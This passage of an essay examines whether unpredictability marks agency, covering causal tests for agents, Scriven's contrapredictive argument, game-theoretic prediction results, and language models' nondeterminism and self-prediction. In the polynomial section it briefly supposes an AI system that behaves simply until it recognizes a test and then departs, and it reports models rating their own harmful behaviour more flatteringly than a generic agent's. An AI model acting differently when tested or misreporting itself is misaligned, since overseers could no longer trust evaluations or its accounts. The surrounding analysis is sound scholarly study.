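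*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* ties agency even more closely to history to resolve a paradox. An ideal optimizer always acts rationally, which makes it predictable, so it seems to lose its freedom. The paper proposes that an agent is not just its program but also a "Continuous Representation of accumulated experience". An observer who knew the program would still need the agent's entire past to predict what it will do.

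Our animal is a counterexample to the claim about learners in general, because an observer needs only its last trial to predict its next action. In the arrow game, four weights summarize everything the PS model has learned in hundreds of rounds. Any finite learner must store the effects of its past in some present state, and an observer who knows that state doesn't also need to know the past. The paper denies that an agent's history breaks down into states of this kind, because its actions would then be predictable from each state. But this assumes that agents are unpredictable, which the argument was supposed to show. The paper does concede that its definition has a weak formal basis.

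### If actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that doesn't depend on who wrote a system's rule. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

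0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. Now change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. The two figures swap, and the mouse should try to go left. If it can discover the change over repeated trials and then does go left, it passes the test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

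A further step in the test is to make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse should then stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

The mouse can be fully predictable and still pass. Anyone who knows the two probabilities can work out what it will do on each kind of ice. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method correctly identifies agents assumes that the agents always choose the best option and break ties in a fixed order. An observer who knew their goals, circumstances and that order could predict their decisions.

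A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had converted the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a program's learned policy usually isn't an agent once training has ended and the policy no longer changes, though the training process is.

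This standard is stricter than the perturbation test, which Dennett's mouse passes by taking a fifth step. A fixed rule such as "walk until you reach the bar" would produce that step, but the rule wouldn't help the mouse if its legs began to carry it backwards.

To pass the test, a system must be able to change what it does in response to information about the effects of its actions, but it doesn't strictly have to get that information by trial and error. People pass easily because we can tell them what has changed. The adult with amnesia would pass if she acted before she forgot what we had told her. A planning program with fixed code could also pass if someone gave it an accurate description of how its actions now worked and it calculated the best action.

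Our animal also passes, at least informally. It settles on the left if the food is always there, and on the right if the experimenter moves the food. Räz denies agency to something that follows the same rule. This report's definition of agency supports Kenton and colleagues here, because it depends on whether a system adjusts to reach its goals, not on where it got the ability to adjust.

When a system adapts well, its behavior can also reveal more about its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a simulation of a doctor whose patients may have two diseases that an observer can't see directly. By changing the diseases and watching how the doctor's treatment policy adapted, the observer could work out how common they were and whether one caused the other. The observer could identify this causal structure with high accuracy even when the doctor's decisions could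 fall well short of the best ones. The changes in treatment were informative because they depended on facts about the patients, so someone who already knew those facts could have used them to predict the changes.

### Settled habits and fixed rules

Successful learning often leads to settled behavior. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) mentions a program that masters the game of go and then has no more need to learn. Similarly, von Foerster cites a theorem that every "operationally closed" system, roughly one whose operations keep feeding back into themselves, gives rise to stable patterns called "Eigen behaviors". His social example is the way two members of a culture greet each other, by shaking hands or by bowing. A calculator set to radians shows how feedback can lead to stability. If we press the cosine key over and over, the display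 settles near 0.739, whatever number we start with.

Mastering a task doesn't seem to reduce the learner's agency, as it would if learning supported agency by keeping a system unpredictable. A competent adult's answers to sums are predictable because she learned arithmetic well, and she seems no less an agent for it. Our animal also keeps its agency after it has settled on the left, since it would still change sides if the food moved.

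Some learners never settle, because their surroundings keep changing. Abel and colleagues tested two versions of a learning program in a small grid world with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards. At each step, the layout had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing without warning. The version that kept learning at a constant rate earned more reward on average than the one that gradually reduced its learning rate to zero. In a world that stayed the same, a program could find a good policy and stick to it.

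Another objection is that a fixed learning rule is itself a routine. If the experimenter hides the food straight ahead, our animal will keep alternating between left and right, because its rule is to switch after every failure. It never notices that switching has failed too. We could add a rule for trying a new direction after several failures, but that rule could also get stuck, as von Bülow's counter did. Learning can't cure sphexishness completely, but no finite system can be completely free of it. A learner can still respond to more kinds of failure than Wooldridge's wasp, and some learners respond to more than others.

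Whether a system learns may depend on how we describe it. Abel and colleagues prove that we can describe any agent as if it were searching through a set of simpler behaviors, which they call a basis, and switching among them as its experience grows. Infinitely many bases will do for any agent in any environment, even if we exclude the agent's own behavior from the basis. They call an agent a continual learner relative to a given basis if it never settles on one behavior.

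With coin-toss rewards, our animal is a continual learner relative to the basis "always left" and "always right", because it never commits to either side. If we add its whole rule, "repeat after food, switch after none", to the basis, the animal has been following one behavior since the first trial and isn't a continual learner. In their later paper on reference frames, Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that the question is what a system is adaptive to, rather than whether it is adaptive.

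In response to the charge of arbitrariness, the 2023 paper argues that practical limits usually suggest a basis. For example, someone building a neural network can treat each possible setting of its weights as a base behavior, and training as the search through them. This is reasonable for engineers, but it doesn't show that every observer must choose the same basis.

But two people who choose different bases for our animal can still agree about everything it does. Both can predict where it will go next if they know about the last trial, and both can predict that it would end up on the other side if the food moved there. The choice of basis affects whether we call this learning, but it doesn't change how the animal responds when the food moves.

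### Hiding the future or tracking success

Learning makes a system's behavior depend both on a past that an observer may not know and on what has worked. These two effects are easy to confuse. To separate them, imagine a second animal that ignores food and switches sides whenever it hears a bell. After each trial, the experimenter flips a second fair coin and rings the bell if it lands heads.

When the experimenter also places the food by coin toss, an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two animals apart. Each stays or switches with equal probability, and each is predictable to someone who knows its rule and what happened on the last trial. If the food is always on the left, the first animal soon goes there every time, while the second keeps wandering and finds food on about half the trials. The second animal is now harder to predict because its choices still depend on a coin,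 but the first seems much more like it is trying to get food.

So learning seems to matter to agency because it tracks success. Dependence on the past is the same in both animals, so it can't explain the difference. An observer who doesn't know the first animal's history may be impressed that it keeps surprising him, but he would have better evidence of its agency if he saw the food and noticed that the animal's choices followed it.

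"Success" depends on which goal we assume. A third animal might leave a side whenever it found food there and return to any side where it found none. If the food were always on the left, it would settle on the right. We could call it a very poor learner, or we could say it was good at avoiding food. If we then moved the food to the right, it would settle on the left, as we would expect of an animal that wanted to avoid food.

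## Modelling the predictor

None of these animals knows that anyone is trying to predict it. A system that does know can try to work out what its predictor expects and then do something else. The *Brawl* player, for example, had learned from the replay which of his reactions the champion was waiting for, so he could have tried holding them back in their next match.

Modelling the predictor seems more promising than tossing coins or learning. A coin lands unpredictably whether or not anyone is trying to win, and a learner often becomes easier to predict as it improves. An agent that outwits its predictor is hard to predict because it has understood something about the predictor.

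### Doing the opposite

Suppose an agent can do one of two things, 0 or 1, and a predictor settles on a prediction *P*. The agent works out *P* before acting, and then does

*A* = 1 − *P*.

The agent does the opposite of what is predicted, so *A* = 1 − *P*. The prediction is correct only if *A* = *P*, which would require *P* to be one half. Since *P* can only be 0 or 1, the prediction is always false.

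To defeat a prediction, an agent has to get it in time, be able to do either thing, and reliably do the opposite of what was predicted. It doesn't need a source of randomness, or even much intelligence. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you enter the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if you enter red, it flashes green. Ismael calls this a perfectly mundane type of system, and a child could build one by crossing two wires.

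Nobody can correctly predict what the box will do if they have to enter their prediction into it, yet few people would call it an agent. So defying predictions is not enough for agency. Ismael says a machine would have to be rather more sophisticated before we could say it intended to defy anyone. It might, for instance, have to recognize predictions in many different forms. One perturbation test is to write the prediction in French on a slip of paper. The box will do nothing, whereas a person determined to prove us wrong will look for a dictionary.

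### Scriven's argument

The box can act against a prediction only if somebody enters it. Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that people can also defy predictions they haven't been told.

Scriven began with self-defeating predictions. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record reveals that they expect another crash, and the driver may then take more care and prove the insurer wrong. Psychologists can avoid this problem by keeping their predictions secret, so Scriven looked for a case in which secrecy wouldn't help.

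He calls someone "contrapredictive" if she values surprise more than the difference between her best and worst options. For example, suppose a general can advance by a road, worth 5 to her, or by a track, worth 3, and surprising the enemy is worth another 4. If the enemy expects her on the road, the track gives her 3 + 4 = 7 and the road only 5. If the enemy expects her on the track, the road gives her 5 + 4 = 9 and the track only 3, so she always does better by taking the route the enemy doesn't expect.

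The general could toss a coin, which would surprise the enemy half the time. But if she knows everything the enemy commander knows about her, and can draw the same conclusions from it, she can work out his prediction and surprise him every time. According to Scriven, this is worth *u*/*n* more than choosing at random, where *u* is the value of surprise and *n* is the number of options. For the general, *u* is 4 and *n* is 2, so the gain is 2.

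Suppose the commander's information correctly implies that she will take the road. She has the same information, so she knows his prediction before she chooses. She wants to defy it, so she takes the track, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies if he predicts the track. His information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. If that information is true, it can't imply a false prediction, so it implies none. Scriven distinguishes a prediction that can't be made from one that is merely kept secret, which is still a prediction.

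Because the general always does the opposite of what the commander expects, a third person who knew the commander's prediction could predict which of two routes she would take. But if she had a hundred routes, he could rule out only one. And if she also knew his prediction, she could take a route that neither man had predicted. With *n* options, she can defy up to *n* − 1 different predictions.

Scriven thinks we could explain her choice exactly afterwards, and that a computer could be contrapredictive too. He doesn't conclude that her choice has no cause.

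Nor does reacting to a prediction always make it false. Scriven discusses a result by Herbert Simon about elections, in which a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate forecast even though the forecast changes people's votes. Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if there were no poll, and that she loses one percentage point for every five points by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get 58%. But a forecast of about 58.3% would come true, since

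60 − (58.3 − 50)/5 ≈ 58.3.

Scriven answers that there may be no such forecast if many voters switch as soon as the poll shows her ahead. If 15% of the electorate would desert her then, she gets 45% of the vote after any forecast above 50%, and 60% after any other forecast. The general likewise switches completely from one route to the other, so the commander can't settle on a prediction in between.

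### Who finishes calculating

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They accept that it wouldn't help the commander to reverse his prediction at the last moment, because the general duplicates and defies his final prediction however often he changes his mind. But they object that Scriven assumes both the general and the commander can finish their calculations.

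To predict the general, the commander has to work out how she will reason, including how she will try to duplicate his prediction. To duplicate it, she has to work through his reasoning, including his attempt to work through hers. So how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Scriven takes for granted that some pair of amounts would allow both to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and say they find no reason to accept it.

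A simple model shows how it could fail. Say that each of them needs at least one more step of calculation than the other uses. If he uses *p* steps and she uses *a*, then both can finish only if

*p* ≥ *a* + 1 and *a* ≥ *p* + 1.

These can't both be true, because together they imply that *p* is at least *p* + 2. If he has time for 2,000 steps and she has time for 1,000, he finishes and she doesn't, so she never learns his prediction and can't deliberately defy it. If she has time for 2,000 and he has time for 1,000, he runs out of time and has to guess.

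On this view, for any predictor there could be an agent it can't predict, and for any agent there could be a predictor that predicts it correctly. It doesn't follow that some agent could defeat every predictor, just as it doesn't follow from every number having a larger one that some number is larger than all the others. Scriven might give the general as much time to calculate as she needs. Lewis and Richardson answer that the commander could then have as much time as he needs too, and if the premise is false, neither would ever stop.

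This seems right about secret predictions, and it creates a problem for anyone who thinks the general's agency depends on her being able to defy predictors. If the commander bought a faster computer, the general would go from unpredictable to predictable. Nothing about her would have changed, and she would be just as able to choose a route and find another if a bridge was down.

Their reply doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its prediction. Ismael allows the predictor in her example unlimited information, time and computing power. It still can't work out in advance what the box will do, because its prediction is one of the causes of what the box does. To work out which light will flash, it first has to work out what it will enter, but what it enters is supposed to depend on which light will flash.

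This can look like a contradiction in a deterministic world. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything, a being that knew both should be able to say which light will flash. But it can know the answer without being able to enter it. Suppose that the predictor enters "green" whenever it can't find a prediction that will come true. Anyone who knows this, including the predictor, can tell that the box will flash red. The predictor just can't enter "red", because the box would then flash green. An observer who watches from outside and keeps quiet has no such difficulty. (Ismael also argues that no predictor inside the universe could have all the information it needed, because influences it hasn't yet heard of may still arrive before the light flashes.)

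### Forecasts that stay secret

So if a predictor has more computing power than an agent and keeps its forecast secret, the agent may be unable to work out the forecast and defy it. The agent can still protect itself by choosing at random, as the general could by tossing a coin. The LessWrong post *more on predicting agents* illustrates the importance of computing power with an agent whose acts follow a polynomial of degree *k* and a predictor that can represent only polynomials up to degree *j*.

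Suppose an agent produces the number *x*² at each time *x*, so *k* is 2. A predictor that can represent only straight lines receives 0 at time 0 and 1 at time 1, and predicts 2. The agent produces 4. No straight line fits all three numbers, so this predictor will keep making mistakes. A predictor that can represent quadratics needs only these three observations to find the rule, and will then correctly predict 9, 16 and every later number. In general, if *k* is no greater than *j*, the predictor can find the polynomial after *j* + 1 exact observations.

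An agent that knew its predictor's limit could exploit it. The cubic polynomial

*x*² + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

also gives 0, 1 and 4, because the second part is zero at each of the first three times. At time 3 it gives 15, when the quadratic predictor expects 9. The agent would seem to follow the simple rule until the moment it chose to depart from it, as an AI system might if it could recognize a test. But a predictor that could represent cubics would need only one more observation to find this rule too.

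Neither polynomial is trying to do anything, and the cubic isn't more of an agent just because a weaker predictor fails to predict it. The post suggests that we can think of one agent's intelligence relative to another's as its ability to predict the other. A commenter objects that, by this standard, nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator. Others discuss pathogens that evolve resistance to drugs. One commenter points out that these pathogens only react to what we have done, even though they can seem like hostile opponents that foresee our next move.

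### "I think that you think"

In matching pennies, each player wants to predict the other, and neither announces anything. Suppose the mismatcher, who wants the coins to differ, habitually plays heads. The matcher notices and plays heads too. If the mismatcher foresees this, she will play tails, and if the matcher foresees that, he will also play tails. At each level in the table, the player assumes that the opponent is one level below.

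| Level | Player | Expects | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wants a difference | Nothing in particular | Heads |
| 1 | Wants a match | Heads | Heads |
| 2 | Wants a difference | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | Wants a match | Tails | Tails |
| 4 | Wants a difference | Tails | Heads |

A player at any level is completely predictable to an opponent who knows that level and reasons one step further, so moving up a level doesn't make a player unpredictable in general. By level 4, the player who wants the coins to differ is back to playing heads, and someone who saw only her coin couldn't tell whether she chose it through a long chain of reasoning or out of habit.

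Reasoning too far is also a mistake. The level-3 matcher plays tails because he expects his opponent to have seen through him, so he loses to someone who plays heads out of habit. He needs to know how far his opponent reasons, which his opponent has an incentive to hide.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, built artificial players of this sort that learn as they play. The simplest tracks how often its opponent chooses each option, without treating the opponent as having beliefs. The next assumes its opponent is the simplest kind and works out what that opponent has learned about it. More sophisticated players also have to estimate how sophisticated their opponent is. In simulated games against a random opponent, Devaine and colleagues tried to predict each player's choices using a simple statistical model of the past moves. The model's accuracy fell from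 86% to 72% as the players became more sophisticated. Deeper reasoning therefore made the players harder to predict for an observer using a simple model, although anyone who knew their equations could predict far more of their behaviour.

### Two rational players

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games, perfectly rational players can never learn to predict each other.

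In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for treats. If both play heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both play tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A buys B a coke, and if A plays tails and B plays heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of the treats. We assume for now that they care only about today's treat.

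Suppose A expects B to play tails and so is certain to play tails himself. If B is good at predicting A, she will expect this and play heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. This happens whenever either player's prediction leads to a definite choice. If the other player predicts that choice well, the response will also be definite, and the two predictions can't both be right. For both to predict well, at least one has to choose at random, and the other has to know the odds.

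But a rational player chooses at random only if both options seem exactly equally good. Say that B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. If *u* is how much she values an outcome, she will be indifferent only if

0.127 *u*(buying a cone) + 0.873 *u*(eating chips) = 0.127 *u*(drinking a coke) + 0.873 *u*(buying a shake).

Foster and Young assume that chance fixed her tastes before the game began, and that they could have taken any value within some range. On any given day, she could have reached only a finite number of predictions from the moves so far, so the probability that her tastes exactly satisfy the equation for one of them is zero. So every day, at least one player is predicting badly.

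Their full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, and it holds whatever method the players use to learn. In the published version, the probability a player assigns to an opponent's action is substantially wrong for some positive fraction of the time. This is a worse failure than being unable to guess a coin toss, where a player can still know the odds.

The result applies to the players, who have to act on their predictions in view of their opponent. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regularities. For example, if each player in a game like matching pennies just responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies settle to those of the mixed strategy. An observer who also knew both players' preferences and how they learn could work out every choice in advance. A and B are unpredictable to each other for much the same reason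 that Ismael's box is unpredictable to whoever has to enter the prediction.

### People against guessing machines

Real people are much worse at being unpredictable than these theorems might suggest. In 1953, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that plays a version of matching pennies against a person. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains how it works. The machine secretly predicts whether the player will move a lever left or right. It scores a point if the prediction is correct, and otherwise the player scores. The machine looks for certain types of pattern in the player's moves and stores the ones it finds.

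According to Boing Boing, an online version of the game is very difficult to beat. If so, people must leave patterns even when they try not to, because someone who moved the lever at random would win half the points on average.

The machine's secrecy works only while the player doesn't know its rule. Whenever the moves so far determine its guess, a player who knew the rule and had a record of those moves could work out the guess and push the lever the other way. He would be doing what Scriven's general does, and the machine couldn't prevent this because it doesn't model players who can predict its guesses.

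Devaine and colleagues tested whether people do better when they think about an opponent's thoughts. Twenty-nine people took part, and the researchers excluded three who did very badly on a control task. Each participant played four games of "hide and seek" as the seeker, choosing between two places, and four sessions of a gambling task, choosing between two slot machines. Both tasks used the same four computer programs, but for hide and seek the researchers told participants they would face four different players and seated them together so that they would think they were playing each other. One program chose at random but favored one option 65% of the time, while the others adapted to the participant with varying sophistication.

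Both tasks had the same options and the same feedback, which was only whether each choice was correct. Participants beat the more sophisticated programs when they thought they were playing people, but lost to them when they thought they were gambling. Models with several levels of "I think that you think" explained their choices best only when they thought their opponents were people.

The study tested 26 people in one laboratory, so the result needs repeating. Playing against others may also have made participants try harder, but that alone wouldn't obviously explain why their choices fitted a different kind of model.

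The participants were wrong about their opponent in both tasks, because it was a program, not a person or a slot machine. Mistaking it for a person was more useful than mistaking it for a slot machine, because the program tracked what they did and acted on it. The instructions changed how much agency they were likely to see in it, but whether the intentional stance worked depended on the program. This supports Dennett's answer to Nozick's Martians, that we can choose whether to adopt the stance but can't choose whether it works.

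### When it pays to be predictable

A predictable player loses money in matching pennies, but a predictable borrower can gain. Say that a lender can hand over $100 and will get back $110 if the borrower repays, and nothing otherwise. If the borrower repays with probability *q*, the lender expects to gain only if

110*q* > 100,

which means that *q* has to be above about 0.91. Someone who repays 95% of the time gets the loan, and someone who would toss a coin doesn't. An agent that made itself unpredictable here would only be harming itself.

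Newcomb's problem, which Nozick made famous, is a more extreme case. Omega, the imaginary predictor, offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, or nothing if Omega predicted that you would take both. Omega has already made its prediction and left.

If Omega is right with probability *q*, people who take only the opaque box get 1,000,000*q* dollars on average, and people who take both get 1,000,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000. At *q* = 0.99, the averages are $990,000 and $11,000. Taking only the opaque box yields more on average whenever *q* is above 0.5005.

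Many philosophers would still take both boxes. They argue that the money is either there or not, and that in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. But even they can agree that it would be better to be someone whom Omega expects to take one box, since Omega rewards people for being predictable in that way.

One variant gives the agent more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor's whole calculation and find out whether the opaque box is full before choosing. That sounds like an advantage, but once the agent knows what is in the box, it can always get another $1,000 by taking both. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's calculations, but it may be able to foresee this conclusion. Suppose that it fills the box only if it can establish that the agent will take that box alone. Three simple agents would then do as follows:

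| What the agent does | Opaque box | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates the predictor, then takes both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Simulates the predictor, then does the opposite of what it expects | Empty | $0 |

The predictor can't establish that the third agent will take one box, because the agent would respond to that prediction by taking both. So the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent treats this as a prediction that it will take both, defies it, and takes only the empty box. It has defeated the predictor but done worse than either of the other agents. An agent that wanted the million would do better not to use its simulation, or at least not to let the result affect its choice.

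### Keeping promises

A promise resembles a prediction that someone publishes about herself and then makes true. Ismael thinks decisions in general work somewhat like this. She imagines asking a predictor what answer it is about to display on its screen. Whatever it displays will be correct, so it can choose the answer whose effects it likes best. In the same way, she says, you can't be wrong about what you are deciding to do while you decide it, and your decision then helps bring about the future you want.

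We don't seem to see someone who reliably keeps her promises as less of an agent than someone who often breaks them, as we would if predictability removed apparent agency. The travelers in *Before Sunrise*, who promise to meet again on a station platform, can do so only if each can predict that the other will be there. Suppose one of them always keeps her word, so her friends are sure that she will go. If her train is canceled, they expect her to take a bus, and if the travelers had agreed on a different station, her friends would have expected her there. They are predicting what she will do from what she promised, and a list of her usual movements would be of little use.

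A man who crosses the same platform every day on his way to work may be as easy to predict as Wooldridge's wasp. But he would look more like the wasp if he had promised to meet someone at another station and crossed the usual platform anyway.

Promise-keeping can become mechanical too. Suppose someone promised to return a borrowed axe on Friday, and did so even though the owner had just threatened to kill his neighbor with it. That person would seem to have lost sight of what promises are for. We would probably see more agency in a person who broke the promise, even if all her friends had known she would.

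## Judging whether AI systems act with agency

People can predict that a friend will keep a promise without knowing anything about her brain. The developers of a language model can inspect every number in the model, but they often can't predict what it will do next.

### Running a model again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a fixed calculation gives every token in the vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. A program called a decoder then picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities. In an AI agent, another program finds commands in the text, such as a web search or a file edit, carries them out, and returns the results to the model as more text.

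The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which imitates chance by following a fixed rule. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, express the output *Y* as

*Y* = *D*(*P*(· | *S*), *R*).

Here *S* is the information available to the system, *P* gives the model's probabilities for the next tokens, *R* is the state of the random-number generator, and *D* is the decoder's rule for choosing. If all of these are fixed, along with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the way the computer does its arithmetic, the system produces the same text every time.

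Users rarely see such consistency. Even if the decoder always takes the most probable token, a commercial service can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can matter:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

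A server processes many people's requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can affect rounding. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences near the start of an answer can grow until the model follows a different chain of reasoning. This looks like chance to the user, but someone who controlled all the requests could repeat the answer exactly, just as anyone who could see the food could predict the animal that chose according to its last reward. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that gives identical outputs however many requests arrive, though with some drawbacks. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem, with no fundamental limit preventing it.

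A developer who reruns a model finds out what it does by having it repeat the whole computation, which is not a shorter way to predict its output. She can't look the output up in a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token prompts, and nobody could list a reply to each. She could make a real prediction by running a copy before the original, but the copy would have to do all the same computation.

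To predict an AI agent's actions by running a copy of it, an observer would also have to copy its surroundings. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random numbers can't keep a webpage or a database entry the same, or stop a request to another program from timing out. If a customer-support agent looks up an order a minute later than its copy did, it may find a different order status and take a different action.

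Nobody can yet predict AI systems mechanically so well that considering their goals adds nothing, which is the situation the observer-relative argument describes. A developer who wants to know which file her coding agent will open does better to ask which file would help it fix the bug. By the argument's standard, the agent is still an agent for her, at least until she can run copies of it fast enough to see what it will do in advance.

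### Whether models can predict themselves

Developers have the weights and the results of many tests, while users have little more than the conversation. The model might have a further advantage, because the mechanism that produces its behavior also produces its answers about it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the standard that a model with privileged access to its own state should judge that state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output.

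Binder and colleagues found some evidence of such an advantage in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second did.

However, the two models may have differed in other ways. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences in training data could give a model an advantage at predicting itself without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objection, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. The paper still takes the results as evidence that a model has privileged access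 to the abstractions it has learned, but not that it is aware of its own processing.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model's description of itself is specific to that model. They used nine sets of tests and twelve model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. They compared several ways of predicting these rates. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behavior, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated to it.

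| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model describes itself, given its own past results | 0.19 |
| Another model predicts it from the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
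| The model describes AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, as models rated their own rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject.

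On some of these tests, self-knowledge can add little because models largely find the same subjects hard. But self-prediction was also poor on the tests of how agents follow policies, even though most of the measurable variation there was specific to each model. On those tests the models saw only the start of a long interaction, which would make prediction hard for anyone.

Training a model on records of its own behavior helped it predict the recorded behavior, but also changed how it behaved. The trained model's predictions therefore partly described the model as it was before training. This is a mild version of the problem Scriven's pollster faces, where making a prediction changes the behavior being predicted.

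Models also misjudge how small changes to a prompt will affect them. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave models a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 623, then added a short misleading statement. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Yet each model said no when the researchers showed it both versions and asked whether the change would affect its answer. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, but the code did so in one of five samples.

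High accuracy can be misleading here too, because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore scored models by how much they outperformed a simple rule like this. Most current models did somewhat better than the rule, and further training improved their scores. But tests across models didn't consistently show that the improvement came from access to their own workings.

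There is also evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

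(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were misleading enough to make every predictor wrong.

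These findings may be compatible. Mayne and colleagues asked models to explain one answer and used the explanation to predict their answer in a similar case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they behave in certain ways across many situations. A model's explanation of one decision could contain information about how it decides, even if its general description of itself is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave.

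A model that predicts itself badly could still act towards goals. People misjudge themselves too, and *Agentic Large Language Models* cites classic experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. Poor self-prediction does suggest that a model won't reliably predict when it will get stuck in repetitive behaviour, so it may have to detect the repetition after it has begun.

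### Turning up the temperature

Developers can make a model's choice of tokens more random by raising a setting called the temperature. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the decoder picks that token with a probability proportional to

exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*).

Dividing the scores by a larger *T* brings them closer together, so unlikely tokens come up more often. For example, a coding agent that has just seen a test fail might either read the error message or delete the file. For simplicity, each option is treated as one token, with a score of 2 for reading and 0 for deleting. If only reading the message serves the goal of fixing the bug, the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues gives the values in the last column.

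| Temperature | Chance of reading the message | Uncertainty about the choice | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.13 bits | 0.60 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.53 bits | 0.33 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0.11 |

The agent becomes both harder to predict and less goal-directed. Its user may be more surprised when it deletes the file, but has less reason to think it was trying to fix anything.

Some randomness can be useful. The full title of *Stochastic CHAOS* calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition, and a developer might well have an agent write ten different fixes for a bug and keep the one that passes the tests. But the tests, rather than the randomness, would connect the agent's behavior to the goal. If the developer kept one of the ten at random, the agent's output would be just as varied, but the fix would usually be no better than a single attempt.

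### Learning without changing the weights

Learning, the second way of staying unpredictable, can mean two things for a language model. Training changes the model's weights, which developers normally hold fixed once people are using it. Within a conversation, only the text changes. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit argued that this sets language models apart from animals. When he moves his hand, what he sees changes at once. A model's words can also change the world, but he said the loop from its actions back to its learning wasn't really closed, or at least wasn't fast.

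Kenton and colleagues usually don't count a policy as an agent once it has stopped changing, but a model with fixed weights can still respond to what happened earlier in a conversation. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. The error doesn't change the agent's weights, but the error message becomes part of *S*, and a different *S* can produce a different *Y*.

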